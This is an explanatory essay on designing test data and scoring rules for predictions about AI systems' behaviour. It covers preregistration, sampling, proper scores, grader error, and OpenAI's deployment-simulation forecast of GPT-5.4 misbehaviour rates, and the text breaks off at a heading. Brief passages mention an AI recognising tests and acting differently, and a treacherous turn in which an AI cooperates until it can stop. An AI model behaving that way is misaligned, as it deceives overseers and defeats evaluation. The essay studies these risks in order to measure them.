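# Designing Test Data for Predictions About AI Systems

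## Predictions about AI systems and the data that can test them

An AI system is a language model or agent together with its prompts, tools and safeguards. A predictive model of an AI system is a fixed procedure that predicts what the system will do in cases nobody has yet observed. The procedure can be an equation, a second neural network, or a rule as simple as "the same failure rate as last month", but it must give a definite answer, such as a number, a probability, or a yes or no.

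Developers and regulators want such predictions because they have to decide about a release before most of the use has taken place. Tests before release cover a small part of what people will later type. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, notes that users often find prompts that no evaluator tried and that make language models behave in unexpected ways. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) set out the basic ideas and open problems of the subject under that name. The predictions themselves vary a good deal:

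- A failure rate. A developer predicts how often a chatbot will give out dangerous instructions once the public has it. The method in Anthropic's *forecasting rare behaviors* extrapolates from a small set of test queries to the far larger number that follows a release, and the researchers compared their forecasts with actual measurements.
- Success on one task. A program reads the description of a programming job and gives a 70% chance that a certain agent will finish it.
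- The score of a larger model. Researchers train several small language models and predict from their results what a much bigger one will score on a mathematics test.
- A trend. An analyst predicts that the length of task the best agents can complete will double within six months.

Observations can show any of these predictions to be wrong, but usually only if someone collects the data for that purpose. Fitting data are the observations used to build or adjust the predictive model. Test data serve only to compare the prediction with what happened. Much of what people offer as test data is reused data, which someone first collected for another purpose, such as ranking systems or provoking failures. Testing a prediction also requires a target quantity, meaning the exact thing the prediction is about, with its population, time window and measuring procedure. For example, "The chatbot rarely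 makes mistakes" can't be tested as written because it lacks all three of these details.

### Experiments that adjust a model and experiments that test it

Engineers who simulate airflow or car suspensions met this problem long before language models existed, and they sort experiments by purpose. Smith (2015), in *CFD Validation Experiments*, a conference paper on computational fluid dynamics for nuclear plants, distinguishes four kinds. Discovery experiments improve the understanding of a physical process. Calibration experiments supply values for a mathematical model's parameters, such as a reaction rate. Acceptance tests establish whether a component is safe or reliable enough to use. Validation experiments test how well a mathematical model predicts. Roy (2010), in *Design and execution of validation experiments*, a chapter of the textbook he wrote with William Oberkampf, also treats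 this as the primary purpose of a validation experiment. He draws on a hypersonic wind-tunnel programme that ran at Sandia National Laboratories from 1990 to 1997. Its designers planned it from the beginning around the simulation it was to test.

In AI, red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke failures) is most like discovery, a benchmark run before purchase is like an acceptance test, and adjusting a forecast to fit last quarter's logs is calibration. None of these is validation, though people often present the results as validation.

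The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012), a chapter of a report on the reliability of complex models, explains the difference with dropped balls. Take a model of falling with one unknown, the acceleration due to gravity, and adjust it until the computed times match the measured drops of a bowling ball. The adjusted model fits bowling balls quite well. It gives wrong times for a basketball and a baseball, because it leaves out air resistance. More bowling-ball drops would have sharpened the estimate of gravity and left the omission hidden. (Forecasters use "calibration" for something else, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. "Fitting" is the safer word for what the engineers mean.)

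The committee concludes that calling a model simply "validated" is never justified. A proper statement names the quantity predicted, the accuracy, and the domain of applicability, which is the set of conditions under which the predictions are reliable. For example, a statement might say that a model predicts a chatbot's rate of wrong refund advice to within a factor of two, for English-speaking customers of one shop using one version of the chatbot.

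Smith warns against validating a simulation with published results, because journal articles typically leave out inputs that the simulation needs. A benchmark score reported without the system prompt, the sampling settings or the list of tools has the same gap. His remedy is to measure the conditions during the test. Someone who studies the wind around a city does not need to control it, provided they measure it. Likewise, a company cannot control what its customers type, but it can log every prompt, tool result and version number.

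### Conditions for a valid test

A comparison between prediction and outcome can be flawed without the final figure showing it. The conditions below guard against the common flaws. Whether a data set meets them depends mostly on the claim it is used to test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which are reasonable evidence that a system can solve linear algebra questions from a textbook but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert.

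A forecaster must fix a prediction before seeing the outcomes. The outcomes may already exist; a prediction is outcome-blind if nobody who made it had seen them. The usual safeguard is preregistration, a dated record of the prediction, the data to be collected and the rule for scoring. Without this record, a forecaster can look at the outcomes before choosing what to predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a study that compared a large number of infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some high correlations were likely to appear by chance, and an investigator who picked those out and announced them as hypotheses would not have tested them. An evaluator who measures an AI system on fifty categories of harm could likewise pick out chance results and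 present them as predictions.

Test data must also share no items or labelling errors with the fitting data, and it must not be used to tune the predictive model. Shared items are fairly easy to find because the same prompt, or a light paraphrase, appears in both sets. Shared labelling errors are harder to find, and if the same grader (the person or program that marks each output as a failure or not) marked both sets, a predictive model can score well by reproducing them. Trying many models on one test set and keeping the best is a form of tuning. If a team tries twenty worthless predictive models this way, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and the team will report that one.

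Test cases have to come from the domain the prediction is meant to cover. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) accepts statistical predictions about tasks from the same set as the test tasks, but warns that it is unclear how far a capability carries over to another context. The ball-drop example shows that test cases can look closer to the target than they are. The target is a softball falling 100 metres, while the measurements cover three other kinds of ball and stop at 60 metres. The softball's size and density lie between those of the measured balls, but its surface is different. Similarly, two sets of conversations can match in topic and length but come from quite different people. *toward a public science of model behavior* asks for simulated environments that put the AI system in deployment-relevant scenarios. These narrow the gap between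 testing and deployment but do not show how much of it remains.

The evaluator needs a fixed measurement procedure and an estimate of its error. In the National Research Council's example, a slow stopwatch shifts every drop time in the same direction, so repeating the drops does not reveal the error. In Smith's experience, the largest uncertainty in an experiment is one the experimenter does not know about. The Council's committee recommends repeating measurements under the same conditions, even if that means covering fewer conditions, because knowing reality well at a few points is often better than having a vague idea of it at many. For AI outputs, the evaluator can give the same conversation to two graders, or to one grader twice. A common mistake is to change the grader's instructions halfway through the test, which shifts the measured failure rate even though the AI system has not changed.

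A prediction about an AI system must be tested on that same system. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) notes that test results do not predict what happens after someone modifies a foundation model, and providers do update models without changing the product name. Testers can just as easily make the mistake of testing the language model alone when the prediction was about the product with its filters on. Unlike a falling ball, an AI system may also recognise a test and act differently because of it.

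Both small and large samples can mislead. If the true failure rate is 4%, fifty conversations will contain no failures 13% of the time, so finding none is little evidence against a prediction of 1% or 4%. With a million conversations, a significance test will reject a prediction of 2% when the true rate is 2.1%, an error few people would care about. The National Research Council describes both problems, and its committee prefers to estimate the size of the discrepancy, with error bands, and compare it with a specified tolerance.

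Finally, the evaluator names a baseline and a criterion of failure beforehand. A baseline is a simple rival prediction that a useful predictive model has to beat. The classic baseline for weather is that tomorrow's high will equal today's. In Norman, Oklahoma, 90% of actual highs fell within 14°F of that guess and 90% fell within 6°F of the National Weather Service forecast, so the forecast beat the baseline. The forecast's average error alone would not have shown this. The criterion of failure may be "wrong by more than a factor of two" or a threshold on one of the scores that forecasters use. Choosing the criterion before seeing the results matters more than its exact form, because anyone who has seen them can choose one that the prediction passes.

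### Choosing cases where rival predictions differ

A baseline also helps to decide which cases are worth collecting. For example, one model might predict a coding agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and another from the number of files the agent must edit. If both predict 95% on short tasks in a single file, even a thousand such tasks will not show which model is better. That comparison requires tasks where their predictions differ, such as short tasks that involve editing thirty files or long tasks in a single file.

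Philosophers have wanted something similar from scientific theories. Karl Popper held that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one we would have expected to fail if we had not known the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Alan Musgrave's view that a prediction is novel if the best available rival theory does not make it too. Einstein's account of Mercury's orbit met this standard because physicists could not straightforwardly derive the same result from Newtonian mechanics.

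This conflicts with the need for representative cases. An evaluator who collects only disputed cases learns which rival does better on them, but not how accurate either is in ordinary use. Sampling disputed and undisputed cases at known rates lets the evaluator measure both. If two predictive models disagree on 500 of 10,000 tasks, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten disputed ones. The evaluator can instead draw 100 from the disputed tasks and 100 from the rest, compare the rivals on the disputed 100, and give the disputed group a weight of 5% when calculating overall accuracy.

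### Whether the prediction has to come first

Philosophers have long disputed the reasoning behind the rule about fixing predictions in advance. They say that a theory accommodates data when a theorist builds it to fit those data. Predictivism is the view that data support a theory more strongly if the theory predicted them than if it accommodated them.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher makes it attractive to think that data support a hypothesis more strongly when the hypothesis predicted them. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 flips beforehand, including heads on the hundredth, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would bet on the second person's prediction for the last flip but not on the first person's. Maher explains that a run of successful predictions is evidence of a reliable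 method, whereas reciting known results is not. John Maynard Keynes had thought the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data generally have some independent reason for it, and that this reason supports the hypothesis whether it was proposed before or after the data were seen.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, put the difference down to noise. Data contain random error, and a curve with enough adjustable parameters will follow the error as closely as the pattern, after which it predicts new data badly. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory on part of the data and predicts the rest accurately. Annie builds hers on everything. Is Penny's theory the better guide to future data? It depends on what else we know. One way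 to estimate a model's predictive accuracy is the Akaike criterion:

log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, so an additional parameter improves the score only if it improves the fit enough. If we can calculate this score for both theories, knowing who saw which data adds nothing. If we do not know the theories or how the two scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie. They propose that accommodation is defective only when the method of fitting fails to guard against overfitting.

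Some accommodation is plainly harmless. In an example from Hitchcock and Sober, a woman measures her desk with a tape, reads off 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She doesn't need to predict the width first. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, accept the example but point out that it contains little theory. The argument covers the step from raw data to a pattern, and scientists also take larger steps. Douglas and Magnus also object to judging the matter from a standpoint of perfect information, which no working scientist has.

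For predictions about AI systems, it is better to look at what an outsider can count than to rely on taste. If it were a matter of taste, the second objection would seem to me decisive in practice.

The adjustable parts of a predictive model include its equation, the choice of prompts, the wording of the grader's instructions and the choice of which conversations to leave out as "not relevant". No published parameter count (k) includes the last three. An outsider therefore can't tell how much the model was adjusted to fit the data, like someone who does not know how Penny and Annie worked, and a dated prediction is the best available evidence against overfitting. Old logs can serve as well as future ones if the forecaster can show that nobody on the team had seen them.

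### Chan's prediction evaluations

Chan describes a procedure, called a prediction evaluation, for testing how well people understand an AI system. Someone runs a first set of tests on the system and gives the results to an actor, such as the developer's evaluation team. The actor predicts the results of a separate set of tests, and a judge compares the predictions with what the system does.

His worked example is a hypothetical licensing regime. A developer submits an AI system with its test results. The regulator builds new tests in the same category of task but with more varied inputs, and puts the developer in a monitored environment where the developer cannot run the tests. The developer reads a detailed description of each test and predicts, yes or no, whether the system will succeed. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that the developer does not understand well how the system's behaviour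 generalises, and the regulator could then ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

The 50% mark is too generous. If the system succeeds on nine tests in ten, a developer who always predicts success scores 90% without showing any understanding of the system. In an appendix, Chan proposes a better standard, comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts such as the system's size and training compute. He also notes that underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it. But a regulator who penalises only underestimates will encourage developers to overestimate everything, so he suggests judging the reasoning along with the answer.

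Chan acknowledges that the exercise may not be worth the effort. A developer in doubt could run a wider range of tests instead of making predictions, and perhaps nobody predicts well enough for the scores to distinguish between developers. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, an earlier post he cites, raises a more worrying objection. People most want to predict something like a treacherous turn, in which an AI system cooperates until it is in a position to stop, and it is very unclear why skill at predicting other behaviour would transfer to that. The domain condition is hardest to meet in this case.

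### A plan for testing a prediction about refund advice

Suppose a shop is about to update its support chatbot, and a predictive model predicts that the new version will give wrong refund advice in 2% of conversations. An audit found that the current version does so in 4%, so the natural baseline, which assumes no change, predicts 4%.

Stated in full, the target quantity is the share of conversations in which the chatbot makes at least one statement about refund eligibility, amounts or deadlines that contradicts the shop's written policy on that day. The share covers all conversations that customers open with the new version between 1 and 30 November, not only those about refunds. If a fifth of all conversations touch on refunds, 2% of all conversations is 10% of refund conversations, and a team that confuses the two will find the prediction wrong by a factor of five.

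The sampling frame, the list from which the evaluator draws, is the complete server log for the month, including conversations that customers abandoned. A computer selects conversations from it at random. A block of consecutive conversations would be easier to collect but a much worse sample, because if a faulty help page was online for one afternoon, the page might have affected every conversation in the block or none of them.

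Two employees who do not know the predicted figure read every sampled conversation against the policy. A third rereads each conversation that either of them flagged, to remove false alarms. The shop also plants fifty conversations with known errors to measure how many the readers miss. It uses human readers because even a fairly accurate automatic grader could lead it to reject a correct prediction. A grader that catches 90% of the bad conversations and wrongly flags only 2% of the good ones would report that 3.8% of conversations were bad when the true figure was 2%.

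How many conversations? The evaluator wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting the prediction if the rate really is 2%, and a 90% chance of rejecting it if the rate is 4%. The standard approximation for a one-sided test is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 1.282 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 580

1.645 and 1.282 are the points on the normal curve for the 5% and the 90%. A sample of 580 should contain about 12 bad conversations if the prediction is right and about 23 at the baseline rate. In October, the shop writes down its rule, which is to reject the prediction if the sample contains 18 or more bad conversations. This would happen slightly less than 5% of the time if the true rate were 2%, and about 89% of the time if it were 4%.

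If the readers find 11, the rate is 1.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.1% to 3.4%. This result rules out the baseline and is consistent with the predicted 2%, but it is also consistent with 3%. Telling 2% from 3% with the same error rates takes about 2,000 conversations, so it helps to know the rival figure before ordering the sample. The test also detects errors in only one direction. A true rate of 0.5% would make the prediction four times too high without triggering the rule, so the shop should report the interval as well as the verdict.

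Suppose the shop tests the prediction on complaints instead of a random sample of conversations. Of 100,000 conversations in November, 2,000 contain wrong advice, exactly as predicted. One in ten of those customers complains, and so does one in a hundred of the others, about things like late parcels. The complaints file then holds 200 conversations with wrong advice and 980 without. That is a rate of 17%, more than eight times the predicted 2%, so the prediction looks wrong. The shop could correct for this only if it knew the two complaint rates, and it would have to read a random sample to learn them. A larger file would not help either. The file also misses some of the worst cases, in which the chatbot wrongly told customers that they had no right to a refund and they believed it.

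## Measuring how accurate a prediction was

The shop in the refund example had one figure to accept or reject, but an evaluator with predictions for twenty kinds of failure, or for a thousand tasks, usually wants to know how far off the predictions were and whether rival predictions were more accurate. The right score depends on whether the forecaster predicted a direction, a quantity or a probability.

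### Directions and quantities

The least demanding kind of prediction gives only the direction of a change, for example that a new version of a chatbot will produce more hateful content than the old one. The score is the share of predictions that got the direction right. This score ignores the size of the change, so a mistake about a category of content that tripled counts the same as a mistake about one that barely changed.

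When a category's failure rate barely changes, whether a forecast gets the direction right is mostly luck. If the old and new rates are each based on thirty failures, a true rise of 5% will look like a fall more than 40% of the time. The evaluator should therefore report small changes separately and preregister the cut-off. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's forecasts for disallowed content had the right direction in 20 of 27 cases over three releases, and in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

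For a quantity there are two common measures:

absolute error = |predicted − observed|

factor error = the larger of predicted/observed and observed/predicted

Suppose a forecaster predicts 20 failures per 100,000 outputs and 30 occur. The absolute error is 10 per 100,000 and the factor error is 1.5. A forecast of 310 where 320 occur has the same absolute error but a factor error of only 1.03, so absolute error alone doesn't show that the first forecast was much worse in proportion. Factor error doesn't account for the number of failures involved, so predicting 1 and observing 3 looks worse than predicting 200 and observing 400. It also depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. If an agent solves 99% of tasks and the forecast was 98%, the factor error is 1.01 for successes and 2 for failures. Neither measure shows whether the forecast was too high or too low, so that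 needs a separate column.

Forecasters often give an interval instead of a single number. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the outcome, and 90% intervals should contain about 90% of outcomes. Ten intervals are too few to check this well, because a perfectly honest forecaster will miss two or more of them 26% of the time. Coverage also hides width. Someone who gives absurdly wide intervals nine times and an absurdly narrow one the tenth time gets 90% without knowing anything. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, propose an interval score that takes both into account. For a 90% interval, where lower scores are better, it is

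interval score = width + 20 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside)

If a forecaster predicts that a trend will double every 4 to 8 months and the answer is 9 months, the score is 24, which is 4 for the width of the interval plus 20 for missing by one month. An interval from 1 to 13 months would have scored 12, its width, because it contains the answer. The penalty of 20 per month is 2 divided by 10%, the share of outcomes that the forecaster expects to fall outside the interval.

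### Why a high correlation can accompany bad forecasts

The correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which people often use to summarise a set of forecasts, can be perfect even when every forecast is wrong. Suppose the forecasts for four categories are 5, 10, 20 and 40 failures per 100,000, and the outcomes are 15, 30, 60 and 120. The correlation is 1, although every forecast is too low by a factor of three. It is still 1 after taking logarithms, because tripling every rate adds the same constant to each logarithm.

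Correlation also rises with the spread of true rates across categories. If true rates typically differ from their middle value by a factor of 4.5, and forecasts are typically too high or too low by a factor of two, the correlation on the log scale is about 0.91. It would be much lower if the forecasting errors were the same but the true rates were closer together. A high correlation does show that the forecaster can tell common failures from rare ones, which is useful for deciding what to work on first.

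A model can also predict a distribution correctly but get the individual cases wrong. *Validation of imprecise probability models* (Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg) describes an imaginary weather model with its seasons reversed. It predicts the year's distribution of daily temperatures exactly, but the correlation between its daily predictions and the actual temperatures is close to −1. Likewise, a predictive model may forecast correctly that an agent will solve half of a set of tasks and be wrong about every task. For predictions that concern only the distribution, the paper measures the area between the predicted and observed cumulative distributions. This area equals the absolute error when the prediction and the observation are both single numbers.

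### Probabilities for single events

A forecast that gives an agent a 70% chance of finishing a programming job can't be right or wrong about that one job in the ordinary sense. The evaluator scores many such forecasts and averages. Write p for the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the agent finished and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = −log p if y = 1, and −log(1 − p) if y = 0

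Lower Brier and log scores are better. If a prediction gives a 70% chance of success, a success gives a Brier score of 0.09 and a log score of 0.36, while a failure gives 0.49 and 1.20.

Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q) and is smallest at p = q. The plain distance |p − y| lacks this property. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), which is smallest at p = 0 whenever q is below one half, so a forecaster who believed that a failure had a 30% chance would get the best expected score by stating 0%.

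The two proper scores penalize errors about rare events very differently. Suppose the true probability of a failure is 0.1% and someone forecasts 1%. Compared with a perfect forecast, this mistake raises the expected Brier score by 8% and the expected log score by 85%. An average Brier score therefore hides large proportional errors about rare failures. The log score has the reverse drawback, since the whole average becomes infinite if a single event happens that the forecaster gave zero probability. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting tournament Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

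A calibration curve helps explain a poor score. The evaluator groups similar forecasts, such as those between 65% and 75%, and plots how often the event happened in each group against the group's average forecast. Points on the diagonal mean good calibration. With twenty tasks in a group, a true frequency of 70% has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so an uneven curve may only reflect chance. The curve also doesn't show whether the forecasts distinguish between tasks the agent is more and less likely to solve. If an agent solves 60% of tasks, a forecaster who says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which tasks to give it. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal as making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated.

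AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only that separation. It is easiest to compute from pairs of one success and one failure:

AUROC = (pairs in which the success had the higher forecast + half the ties) / all pairs

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dividing every probability by ten leaves AUROC unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities are too high or too low. Accuracy-rejection curves, which show how accuracy changes as the evaluator drops the least certain cases, also depend only on ranking.

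### Rates of rare failures

A predicted failure rate is one probability applied to every output, so the evaluator can add up the log scores. If a sample of N outputs contains K failures, the total for a forecast p is the binomial negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p))

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Williams and colleagues used this score for their preregistered tests, because factor error, though easier to understand, does not lend itself well to statistical testing. Here is how six forecasts score when 100,000 outputs contain 30 failures:

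| Forecast per 100,000 | Factor error | NLL | Nats above the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 286.3 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 2 | 279.1 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 275.5 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 1 | 273.3 | 0 |
| 45 | 1.5 | 276.2 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 2 | 282.6 | 9.2 |

The forecast of 20 scores about 10.8 nats better than the forecast of 10, which means that thirty failures were nearly 50,000 times more probable under the first. Both forecasts are still too low, but the difference in NLL does not show this.

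The table also shows that the NLL penalizes overestimating by a factor of two more than underestimating by the same factor (9.2 nats versus 5.8). For dangerous failures, most people would want the opposite, as Chan did when he called underestimates the worse mistake. The evaluator can't correct this asymmetry by reweighting after seeing the results, but can report the factor error and its direction next to the NLL.

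The penalty also grows with the number of failures. A forecast that is too low by a factor of 1.5 gets a penalty of 2.2 nats when there are 30 failures and about 22 when there are 300. An average over categories therefore mostly reflects the common ones, and a predictive model could predict every rare, severe failure badly without much effect on its score.

A forecast of exactly zero causes trouble, because log 0 is infinite and so is any ratio with zero underneath. Forecasters who take their prediction from a finite sample often meet this problem, and the usual remedy is Jeffreys smoothing:

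smoothed rate = (K + 1/2) / (N + 1)

No failures in 100,000 outputs then becomes a rate of 0.5 per 100,000, and no failures in 1,000 outputs becomes 50 per 100,000. The second rate reflects the sample size more than the AI system's behavior. Factor errors for categories with zero or one failure therefore depend partly on the formula. Williams and colleagues smooth the forecasts and baselines in their tests but score them against the raw counts.

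### Noise in the outcome

The observed failure rate is an estimate of the true rate. The standard error of a count of rare events is roughly its square root, so 30 failures in 100,000 outputs have a standard error of about 5.5, or 18%. A true rate of 25 or 35 per 100,000 could easily have produced them. Forecasts of 27 and 33 differ by only 0.02 nats on these data, and no choice of score will show which is better. Reducing the error to 5% would take 400 failures, or about 1.3 million outputs at this rate. The error is larger than 18% if the failures come in clusters, for example because three customers caused most of them.

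*Measuring the Predictive Capability of Computational Methods* (Easterling, 2001), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, points out that noisier data make a pass/fail test easier to pass. Suppose an evaluator accepts any forecast within two standard errors of the observed rate. With 30 failures, the evaluator would accept a forecast that is up to 36% off, but with 300 failures the limit would be 11%, so a developer who wanted to pass would have a reason to collect less data.

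Easterling instead proposes estimating the size of the prediction error and subtracting the part due to measurement, using variances rather than percentages. If forecasts for many categories typically miss by 30%, and counting noise alone would produce a typical miss of 18%, the remaining error is √(0.30² − 0.18²) = 24%. This is a typical error for the whole set, so it doesn't show which individual forecasts were good.

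### Comparing a forecast with a baseline

Scores from different sets of tasks are hard to compare because some tasks are easier to predict than others. A skill score measures the improvement over a baseline on the same cases:

skill = (baseline score − forecast score) / (baseline score − ideal score)

The Brier skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one no better than the baseline, and negative for one that is worse. Suppose an agent solves 90% of one set of tasks, and a predictive model has a Brier score of 0.09 on them. Always predicting 90% would also score 0.09, so the model's skill is 0. On a second set, the agent solves half the tasks and another model scores 0.15. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, so this model's skill is 0.4. Only the second model, despite its worse Brier score, has learned more about its tasks than the agent's average success rate.

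Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when they are built from a proper score. A forecaster can sometimes improve their expected skill score by reporting a probability that differs from their actual belief, although with the Brier skill score this advantage shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. It is safer to choose the winner by the underlying score and use the skill score to describe the margin.

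A sign-flip test can help judge whether one forecast beat another by luck. Since both forecasts cover the same categories, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other in each category and test the differences. Suppose the new forecast's NLL minus the baseline's is −6, −4, −3, +2 and −1 nats in five categories. The sum is −12, which favours the new forecast. If neither forecast were really better, each difference could just as well have had the opposite sign. The test goes through all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs and counts those with a sum of −12 or lower. There are three, so the one-sided p-value is 3/32, or about 9%. Winning four categories out of five is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. With only four categories, even winning all of them would give a p-value of 1/16, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

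Williams and colleagues preregistered this test on the mean difference in NLL. A count of wins can lead to a different conclusion, as it did for GPT-5.4, where their forecast beat the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories but not on average. The test also assumes that the categories are independent. If one fault in the forecasting software lowers all the predictions, the twenty categories provide much less evidence than twenty independent trials would.

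### What counts as one observation

Someone who asks one AI system 10,000 questions gets a precise estimate for that system but has still observed only one system. Easterling makes the same point about physical tests, where a single experiment can record thousands of values but is still only one experiment.

The unit of replication, or what has to be repeated, depends on the claim. If the claim is about one chatbot's failure rate, the unit is the conversation, or the customer if the same people return often. If the claim is that a forecasting method works on new AI systems, the unit is the system. Suppose a team tries its method on three systems, with 10,000 outputs from each, and the forecasts are 40% too high, 10% too low and 30% too high. The average error is +20%, but a 95% confidence interval for the method's average error runs from about −46% to +86%. Another million outputs from the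 same three systems would hardly narrow that interval.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier compared 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers, but all the pairs came from reviews of just 82 scientific papers. To obtain confidence intervals, the researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, recalculated the result from all the pairs belonging to those papers, and repeated this 10,000 times. Resampling individual pairs instead would have treated many comments on the same paper as independent evidence. An evaluator can resample customers or whole AI systems in the same way.

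### Errors made by the grader

All of these scores take the observed rate at face value, but a grader produced it. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of good outputs that it correctly leaves alone. The rate it reports is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

A grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would be excellent for most purposes. But if only 30 of 100,000 outputs are real failures, it will flag about 27 of them along with about 100 good outputs. The observed rate is then about 127 per 100,000, more than four times the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that grader errors bias the observed rate upward when the true rate is low and downward when it is high.

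Using the same grader for the forecast and the outcome removes some of this bias, but false alarms in both counts can make a poor forecast look very good. Suppose the new system actually fails 10 times on a forecaster's 100,000 test prompts and 30 times after release. The forecast is wrong by a factor of three. With false alarms included, the grader counts 109 failures before release and 127 afterwards, so the error appears to be a factor of only 1.17.

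An evaluator can correct the observed rate if people also label a subsample of the outputs. The subsample gives estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and rearranging the equation above gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after a paper of 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the exact sensitivity and specificity from the example, the correction turns 127 back into 30. In practice both values are estimated, and Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty in those estimates in the confidence interval. At low failure rates, nearly all of that uncertainty comes from specificity. If people check 1,000 good outputs, they should expect to find one false alarm, and the corrected rate of 30 per 100,000 then has a standard error of about 110. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that on MovieLens, a catalogue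 of films, the estimate of specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

For rare failures, it takes much less work to have people reread everything the grader flagged. In the example, that is 127 outputs, 27 of them real failures. Dividing 27 by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimated total of 30 failures, which no longer depends on specificity. The shop in the refund example used a third reader for the same reason. Sensitivity still has to come from planted failures or a sample of the unflagged outputs, and it can be very low. The grader in *Catching One in Five* (2026) had a sensitivity of roughly 20%, and a failure rate near zero from such a grader is almost no evidence about the true rate.

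A correction calculated from a labelled subsample of one version's outputs may not suit the next version, so anyone predicting a change between two versions of an AI system should have people label outputs from both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested a shared correction on two language models' answers to exam questions. The correction's denominator is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the same grader's denominator was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one of the two subjects examined, using a shared correction gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

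## OpenAI's forecast of misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.4

In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, a version of the language model behind ChatGPT that reasons at length before it answers. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used a method they call deployment simulation to forecast how often the model would misbehave in each of twenty ways. They registered their hypotheses, and in April they compared the forecasts with test data from ordinary conversations between users and the model. One of the three hypotheses failed, another passed only in a form that they do not call confirmatory, and the third rests on an assumption that is hard to check.

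### How deployment simulation works

The method gives the unreleased version conversations that people have already had with its predecessor.

1. The researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the released version. They keep each conversation up to and including the drawn message, which they call the prefix, and delete what follows.
2. The unreleased version writes the next reply, in an environment that imitates the real product.
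3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind on the list, the researchers freeze a grader's instructions, run the grader on the new replies, and take the share it flags as the forecast.
5. After release they run the same graders on real conversations with the new version.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a rental contract. The prefix contains GPT-5.2's first two answers, and GPT-5.4 answers the third question. After release, GPT-5.4 would have written the first two answers too, and the user might have asked something else next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

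OpenAI writes X → Y for replies by version X to prefixes from conversations with version Y. There was no GPT-5.3 Thinking, so the forecast for GPT-5.4 is the failure rate in 5.4 → 5.2.

Three of the same researchers had described an earlier form of the method in a December 2025 post on what they called production evaluations. The 2026 study took its misalignment categories from that work, with small refinements. OpenAI first tried the method as part of a release with GPT-5.4, and published some of the forecasts in the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). There the company claimed only that its earlier research could predict whether a rate would rise very significantly, which is much easier than forecasting the rate itself.

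### Which conversations the forecast covers

The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats and conversations from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming interface (API), and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also left out conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process.

These exclusions don't make the comparison unfair, because they apply to both the forecast and the outcome. But they limit the claim to the number of flagged replies per 100,000 in text-only consumer chats with the Thinking version, among users who had not opted out. A company that builds a customer-service agent on the API learns little from it. Rates in the excluded chats could be higher or lower. For example, people may well choose a Temporary Chat for the subjects on which a chatbot is most likely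 to misbehave.

The forecasts are also for the language model without the other safeguards around it. OpenAI expected a lower rate of policy violations in the actual product.

### The registered test

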